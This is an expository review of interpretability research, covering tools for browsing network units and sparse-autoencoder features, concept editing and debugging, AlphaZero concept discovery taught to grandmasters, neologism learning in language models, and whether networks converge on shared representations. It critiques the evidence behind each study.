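A browser lets people explore a network's own units without first having a concept in mind. *Summit* (2019) describes one for the image classifier InceptionV1. For each class, the browser counts how many images have a given unit among the most active in its layer, and how often one unit strongly drives another in a later layer. An algorithm developed for ranking web pages then selects the most important units. The browser shows them as a graph with one row per layer, and hovering over a unit brings up ten cropped photographs that activate it.

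In the graph for the tench, a kind of fish, the early layers contained detectors for fingers, hands and people, but fish detectors first appeared in a middle layer. This is because most of the training photographs show a person holding the fish. The developers then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because it is venomous, and found no people detectors in its graph.

This comparison makes the finding more convincing, but it comes from a demonstration by the tool's developers, not a user study. The graph also doesn't show how much the tench score depends on people. Editing the hands out of some photographs and running the network again would test that.

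*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups units that respond to the same places in the same images. Its map puts units close together if they often respond to the same images. Preparing this for all 1,000 InceptionV1 classes took less than 24 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. The user can also switch on a group without a photograph and see which later groups respond. This reveals connections between groups, but it activates the chosen group equally at every position in the image, which a real photograph is unlikely to do.

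To test NeuroCartography's groups of units, Park and colleagues showed 244 online workers pieces of photographs for six units at a time and asked which units belonged together. When five units came from one of the tool's groups and the sixth did not, the workers included the sixth 11.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for groups that people had picked by hand. The workers never used the tool, so the experiment tested whether the groups make sense but not what people learn by browsing them.

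Newer browsers mostly cover features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find in language models. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes one of them, Neuronpedia, as a notable tool for exploring these features. Users can type in text to see whether a feature responds. They can also strengthen or weaken the feature, which is called steering, to see how the model's output changes. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool that finds features whose descriptions match a concept the user enters. The user then checks which texts activate those features and tries steering. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) maps the features related to a prepared list of concepts. Steering is the most informative of these steps because it tests a feature's effect and not only its description.

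Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer for models that classify text. In their example, the model sorts news articles by topic and the SAE has 6,144 features, too many to read through. The user picks a type of mistake, such as science articles classified as business, and the tool ranks the features by how common that mistake is among the articles that activate each one. A feature that is active in only two articles could reach 100% by chance, so the tool also shows how often each feature is active.

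Five PhD students who work on interpretability explored this model for 30 minutes each, without a second tool for comparison. They found the rankings helpful, but the tool showed only a few words around each activation. When a feature had a high error rate, they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the article's label was wrong. Copying the words into the test box didn't always reproduce the activation, because a feature can depend on the rest of the article. One student said the quality of the SAEs would limit the tool.

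### Comparing classes and single images

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is a tool designed for people who aren't experts in deep learning. It uses ACE in advance to find ten concepts in 50 photographs of each class, and scores them with TCAV. This produced 1,211 concepts for 143 classes. It then clusters the concepts across classes, so the snow behind huskies and wolves can end up in the same cluster.

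The user picks classes on the left of the screen and clusters of concepts on the right. The middle shows the chosen classes side by side, with lines connecting similar concepts. A grid shows how each concept influenced the score for each photograph.

The evaluation had ten participants, nine of them computer science students, and no comparison tool. Their ratings were mostly positive. A couple of participants noticed that some photographs labelled "tiger cat" actually showed tigers. Anyone can confirm this by looking at the photographs, whether or not the concept scores are faithful.

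Other observations were harder to interpret. One participant asked why the network recognised cabs correctly when every concept had a negative influence, but the tool couldn't provide an explanation. One possible reason is that TCAV measures the effect of a small further step towards a concept, which can be negative even if the concept helped the network to recognise the cab.

### Editing concepts and watching the output

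*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that recommends scientific papers through a list of the user's interests. The system compares sentences from papers the user has chosen with a large inventory of concepts and lists the closest concepts. For each one, it computes a weighted average of the matching sentences, then ranks new papers by how close they are to these averages. The user can add, delete or rename concepts, or ask for more or less of one, and the ranking changes without retraining.

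Twenty computer science researchers tried this system and another in which they could only select or exclude whole papers. They saved the recommendations that interested them. The table gives ranking scores out of 100, which are higher when saved papers appear nearer the top.

| Measure | Editing concepts: before → after | Selecting papers: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the first saved paper | 70.8 → 90.0 | 67.0 → 85.4 |
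| Top 5 | 50.9 → 74.8 | 48.3 → 67.5 |
| Top 20 | 71.7 → 86.2 | 69.2 → 82.0 |

The reported gains of 20% to 47% compare scores before and after editing concepts. Selecting papers gave gains of 18% to 40%, and the difference wasn't significant. The study shows that feedback improves recommendations, but not that feedback on concepts works better than feedback on papers. The comparison is also slightly uneven because participants had already corrected the concept list before the first measurement, deleting about five concepts on average.

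The names in the profile are only a small part of what the system uses. When Mysore and colleagues ranked papers by the concept names alone, without the averaged sentences, a similar score fell from 29.4 to 12.7 on one dataset. Two users whose profiles both list "information retrieval" can therefore get different recommendations for it.

Later systems let people edit a profile written in ordinary language. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) tested one on clothing, film trailers and music, and found that edits moved the recommendations in the intended direction without a significant loss of quality. *CLEAR* (2026) studied a deployed recommender and reports randomised evidence that several of its stages help deliver items matching an interest the user has added. These results concern whether an edit takes effect, which is easier to establish than whether the user understands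 the recommender.

People can also edit a classifier by deleting concepts from a post hoc bottleneck, which changes all its later answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had 30 people do this in nine scenarios and compared their choices with random deletion, an automatic search for the best deletions, and further training. They report that people's choices significantly improved the models without retraining or any images from the new setting. The random deletions matter as a control because removing almost any concept might help a model that relies on too many.

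### From a suspicion to a test

Deleting a concept doesn't always work. Suppose a post hoc bottleneck model separates waterbirds from land birds. A user sees it misclassify a duck on a lawn and suspects that the model relies on water in the background.

A user defines "water" with 20 photographs of lakes and the sea. None contains a bird, because the concept might then come to mean "duck". The comparison photographs show fields and woods. When the tool sorts other photographs by this concept, clear blue skies appear near the top. The user adds skies to the comparison set and fits the concept again, and now grey rivers rank above blue skies.

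Next, the user looks for cases that could prove the suspicion wrong, namely ducks on land and sparrows near water. If the model did well on these, water would probably not be the problem. But it makes many mistakes, and with the new concept on its list, its final step classifies a bird as a waterbird when this score is above zero:

$$-0.5 + 1.0 \times \text{water} + 0.6 \times \text{reeds} + 0.4 \times \text{flat bill}$$

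The user deletes "water" and compares the scores.

| Photograph | Original | "Water" deleted | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lawn | −0.1 (wrong) | −0.1 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| Duck on open water | 0.9 | −0.1 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| Duck on water among reeds | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Sparrow in reeds by the water | 1.1 (wrong) | 0.1 (wrong) | −0.4 |

Deleting the concept fixes neither mistake and causes a third. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons this can happen. Another concept, here "reeds", can carry some of the same information, and the model may have learned too little about the birds themselves to identify them without the background.

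Their remedy, CBDebug, retrains the model on reweighted photographs. It uses the scores for the deleted concept to estimate how much water each training photograph contains. It then makes a copy of the data in which the labels are shuffled, so that water no longer predicts the class. A classifier estimates the probability $\eta$ that a given combination of label and water score comes from the shuffled copy, and the photograph's weight is

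$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

Suppose 45 of 50 waterbirds are on water and 45 of 50 land birds are on land. Shuffling would put about 25 photographs in each of the four groups of bird and background. A waterbird on land therefore gets a weight of 25/5 = 5, and a waterbird on water gets 25/45, or about 0.56. Each group then counts as 25 photographs, and water no longer helps predict the class. Because a few photographs with very large weights can make training unstable, CBDebug also alters some photographs from the common groups, for example by combining a waterbird on water with an image of bamboo.

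In the example, retraining changes the score to −0.5 + 0.1 × reeds + 1.0 × flat bill, which classifies all four photographs correctly. But the user's suspicion came partly from these photographs, so the user needs new ones from all four groups to test the model. Average accuracy could hide a failure. If 95% of the photographs show birds in their usual surroundings and the model gets 99% of those right, it can get 40% of the others wrong and still average 97%.

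Enouen and Galhotra report accuracy for the group on which the model does worst. CBDebug raised this accuracy by up to 26% over the original model on datasets with known shortcuts. Results were strong both when people gave feedback and when a language model chose which concepts to remove.

### Stopping at the first pattern that fits

The user in the example could have stopped once the large weight for "water" confirmed their suspicion. They would have deleted the concept, seen a sensible list of remaining concepts and kept a worse model. This would have been confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs and to give it too much weight.

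People also find patterns where none exist. Park and colleagues included some sets of six random units, and the workers still judged a unit to be part of a group 30.6% of the time, even though they knew that some sets would be random. Someone browsing a network has no such warning and can keep clicking until something looks meaningful.

Expectations can also lead people to reject a correct explanation. One participant in the study by Huang and colleagues said it didn't make sense for background patches to be the top concepts and that others should rank higher. But if the network relies on the background, the user needs to know that.

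In SMILY, the search can reinforce a mistaken belief. Some pathologists felt more certain of a diagnosis when each refinement brought up more images with that diagnosis. But when they refine by example, the tool searches for images close to the chosen examples, without using the patient's image. A pathologist who picks two examples of grade 4 cancer will probably get more grade 4 images, whatever the patient has. One participant worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search.

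Pathologists also used these controls to test the search. When a result surprised them, some removed the feature they thought was responsible and searched again, to find out whether the algorithm had made a mistake or they had missed something. Cai and colleagues found no evidence that SMILY made decisions worse, but they warn about confirmation bias. They suggest a tool could point out refinements the user hasn't tried, or alert the user when evidence for another diagnosis increases.

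Researchers could measure this risk directly by training some networks with a known shortcut and others without it, letting people explore both kinds with a browsing tool, and counting how often they report a shortcut that isn't there.

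## What if a network uses concepts that people have no word for?

People who browse a network's units can pick out only the concepts they recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses "concept" more broadly to include machine-specific concepts, which are coherent, reusable units of information in a network that may have no natural description in human terms. It notes that researchers have done little to identify them. If a network relies on such concepts, a list of named ones leaves out part of its computation, and the closest existing word for a machine-specific concept may describe it poorly.

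An unnamed concept can also distort how named concepts seem to relate to each other. Suppose a model has the concepts "large" and "heavy", which people expect to go together, but its training photographs include many balloons. The two concepts then seem to be opposites unless the model also has the concept "filled with gas". *Concept frustration* (2026) reports that unnamed concepts that disrupt expected relationships make concept-based models less accurate and harder to interpret. Adding the missing concept restored the expected relationships.

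### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network reads a position and gives a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. In the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) write that if strong networks represent the world in ways that bear no resemblance to human concepts, people will struggle to understand even a faithful explanation.

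In the published version, McGrath and colleagues (2022) tested for 116 concepts that they had programmed, along with parts of the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept, they fitted a linear function to the activations, much as with a CAV, at every layer and at many points in training. Many concepts could hardly be read from the activations until about 32,000 of the million training steps, but quickly became readable after that. Readability increased through roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off in the later ones. The same test gave low scores for the raw input and for a network with random weights, so the change came from training.

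AlphaZero's evaluations also came to reflect chess concepts in a familiar order. The number and value of the pieces predicted its evaluations early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero and described a similar order.

AlphaZero matched human concepts less closely in other respects. As it grew stronger, its activations became less closely related to Stockfish's measure of threats. When McGrath and colleagues factorised the activations without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. Those layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, or they may mainly be selecting a move.

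Something that looks unlike human chess may also be an accident of one training run. In one position, experts consider two replies equally good, but two of four training runs gave the first reply a probability of about 90%, and the other runs gave the second a much higher probability.

### Extracting concepts from a search tree

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that might explain AlphaZero's plans. In each position, they compared the line of play that its search preferred with lines that it rated clearly worse. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. The concept is the vector $v$ that solves

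$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the other at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality reverses. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the entries' absolute values, keeps most entries at zero. Suppose the preferred line's activations exceed the other's by (2, 1) at one step and by (1, −1) at the next. The vector (1, 0) qualifies because it gives differences of 2 and 1, but (0, 1) doesn't because it gives 1 and −1. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the constraint as written, so a working version has to require some positive difference.

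Schut and colleagues favoured advanced ideas by using only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the resulting vectors in two ways.

One filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. Each vector's prototypes were positions whose preferred lines satisfy the constraints. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It was trained on some of the prototypes and tested on the rest. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

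Schut and colleagues used the other filter to select for novelty. They ran AlphaZero's own games and human games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors after both filters.

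A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people may already know the idea. A grandmaster may understand a plan but rarely get to play it. The broader evidence for superhuman knowledge has the same weakness. At one late layer, the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of human positions. The extra 5% could come from unfamiliar ideas or just from more varied positions.

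### Four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn the concepts. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names the players as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried a new set. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

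| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

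The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts and fell on 2, so a standard error calculated over the concepts can't be lower than about 0.32. The gain is at most 2.7 times that standard error, so it may still be significant, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

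The larger problem is that the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, although they think experienced players are less susceptible to this. The players may also have become used to AlphaZero's style in general, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Allocating puzzles randomly prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept, the sets can still differ greatly by chance.

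The test of the grandmasters lacked the comparison group that the student networks had. To add one, a second group of grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then take the same test. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) uses a similar design to teach basic chess tactics, with three groups that get no explanations, placebo explanations or real ones. Such a comparison would also help show whether AlphaZero meets a standard that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it, an "ultra-strong" machine learner communicates what it has learned in a form that measurably improves people's own performance.

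It is also unclear how new the concepts are. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the black king's position enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. In another, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn advance beside AlphaZero's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what these examples have in common. They describe the concept as a new combination of known strategies, so the grandmaster may have learned when to break familiar rules.

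### The argument for new words

Schut and colleagues used the puzzles to teach a concept without naming it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will eventually need names. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. For example, researchers once found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new label, such as "sentiment-M", would remind people that the neuron may not respond to what they mean by sentiment.

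A useful word also has to be at the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys very little. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim compare the overly specific word to a complete account of a network's calculations, and the overly general one to testing only its outputs. A word like "doomscroll" is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be used often. Words can also be combined, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

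The argument depends heavily on a premise that is assumed rather than proved. Its main examples are AlphaZero's chess and a famous move by AlphaGo, a related program, that surprised expert players of the board game Go.

### Training a word while the model stays frozen

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In neologism learning, researchers add a new token $w$ and put it into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a $w$ answer". They then adjust only its embedding $E_w$ to minimise

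$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,\, y^+,\, y^-)\big]$$

where $x$ is the request, $y^+$ is an answer that shows the concept and $y^-$ is one that doesn't. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model prefers $y^+$. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this with Gemma, a Google language model. Two of their three words conveyed human ideas to the model. One made Gemma much more likely to write answers of a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The second word raised this chance substantially.

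The third word was meant to convey a concept in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them itself, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Answers requested as "extremely $w$" averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not $w$". In the researchers' example, the first request produced an effusive recipe and the second a refusal. This suggests what Gemma scores highly, but the difference is small, and people could have learned much the same by reading the scored answers.

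### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small Gemma model words for seven simple concepts, each from 2,100 examples, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They then asked the model 12 questions about each word, such as what characterises answers of that kind, and used a stronger model, Gemini, to condense the replies into a description. They also asked Gemma for one-word synonyms.

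A model's description of a word may be made up, so the researchers replaced the word in the request with the description or synonym and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each version of the request closed.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
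| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked almost as well as the words. But a description can produce the right behaviour without being accurate. The description for wrong answers is an instruction to be "overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused" or to reply with a random string of characters. Such answers would be wrong, which helps to explain the score of 127%, but the description would give a reader a poor idea of a word that simply means "incorrect".

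Gemma also gave stranger synonyms, such as "lack" for its single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning that it works for models but people would see it as seemingly unrelated. They didn't test this on people, and some might also guess that "a lack answer" should be brief.

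All seven concepts already have human names, so these experiments test the method but don't show that it can find or explain an unfamiliar concept. A further experiment came closer by teaching Gemma a word for answers that a Gemini model considers more probable than a reference answer, a property that people can define but would have trouble recognising. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

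### Do people need the new words?

These results show that a new word can control a model, but a person can use the word without understanding it. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that new words steered a model better than a common form of fine-tuning did with the same data and settings. But when they asked the model what a new word meant, it sometimes answered with other words it had made up. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports similar problems with learned inputs. When researchers asked a model to put such an input into words, it often gave a generic instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant".

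Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that a name only lets people refer to a concept, and that learning its meaning is a separate task. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that the model could teach a person the concept through examples and quizzes, and the person could then predict whether it applies to new cases. This tests understanding better than steering does, because the person has to apply the concept without the model's help.

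A longer description in ordinary words may also be enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but argue that repeating it every time would be cumbersome, like talking about houses without the word "house". That is a reason to introduce an abbreviation once people understand the description, but it doesn't show that existing words can't express the idea.

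The evidence on this point is mixed. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models look for properties that appear after one chess move but not after another, and describe them in ordinary language. They scored each explanation by how well it carried over to new positions. Their method scored nearly three times as high on average as direct prompting, which suggests that existing words can capture more of a strong engine's play than language models usually manage. *Concept Tokens* (2026) compared a learned token with a full set of definitions in the prompt. For a technique used in language teaching, the definitions sometimes had a stronger effect, but they often made the model neglect other instructions, such as asking a follow-up question. A short word therefore has a practical advantage for the model, whether or not people need one.

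An unfamiliar concept may also be an artefact of the method that extracted it. Extraction methods return directions even from untrained networks, and a failed extraction would also produce a direction with no recognisable meaning. Training on prototypes of the AlphaZero concepts helped a student network more than training on random positions, which is some evidence that those concepts are not artefacts. This result shows that the prototype positions have something useful in common, but not that AlphaZero uses the concept vector to choose its moves. The preprint reports a more direct test, but only for concepts that people had already labelled. Schut and colleagues strengthened a concept's vector, and AlphaZero then solved more of the matching puzzles.

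### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt this because a model that surpasses people will probably rely on ideas that people don't have yet. If many networks learn the same concept, it is less likely to be an accident of one network or one extraction.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they measured how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs and factorised these similarities into 50 dimensions. They then calculated how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Online workers looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the photographs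 had anything in common. The workers found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions but in only 4% of the most shared ones. Models with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting which objects people consider similar.

People can therefore recognise most of the dimensions that networks share. But the unshared dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity structure as the shared ones, so an explanation limited to recognisable dimensions could leave out a lot. Some of the unshared dimensions may be artefacts, because the factorisation returns 50 dimensions whether or not the model has 50 concepts.

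Broader claims of convergence depend on how researchers measure it. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that as networks grow, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what networks converge to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that widely used similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match.

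To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled one network's inputs, recalculated the score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still had similar sets of close neighbours. Two networks might both place huskies next to wolves, for example, but differ in how far they place either from a car. Shared neighbours make it plausible that networks form similar groups, but they don't show that the networks use the same concepts to form them.

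Some of the similarity between language models exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to the models' common design. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input and less alike in the later steps that led to an answer. If this finding holds, concepts that describe the input may transfer between models better than concepts that describe a model's reasoning.

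*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used ratings of meaning from language models and from people to predict how closely listeners' brain activity matched a speaker's. The two sets of ratings predicted the match about equally well, but the aspects of meaning behind the predictions were organised differently. A model can therefore match people's overall accuracy without organising its concepts as they do.
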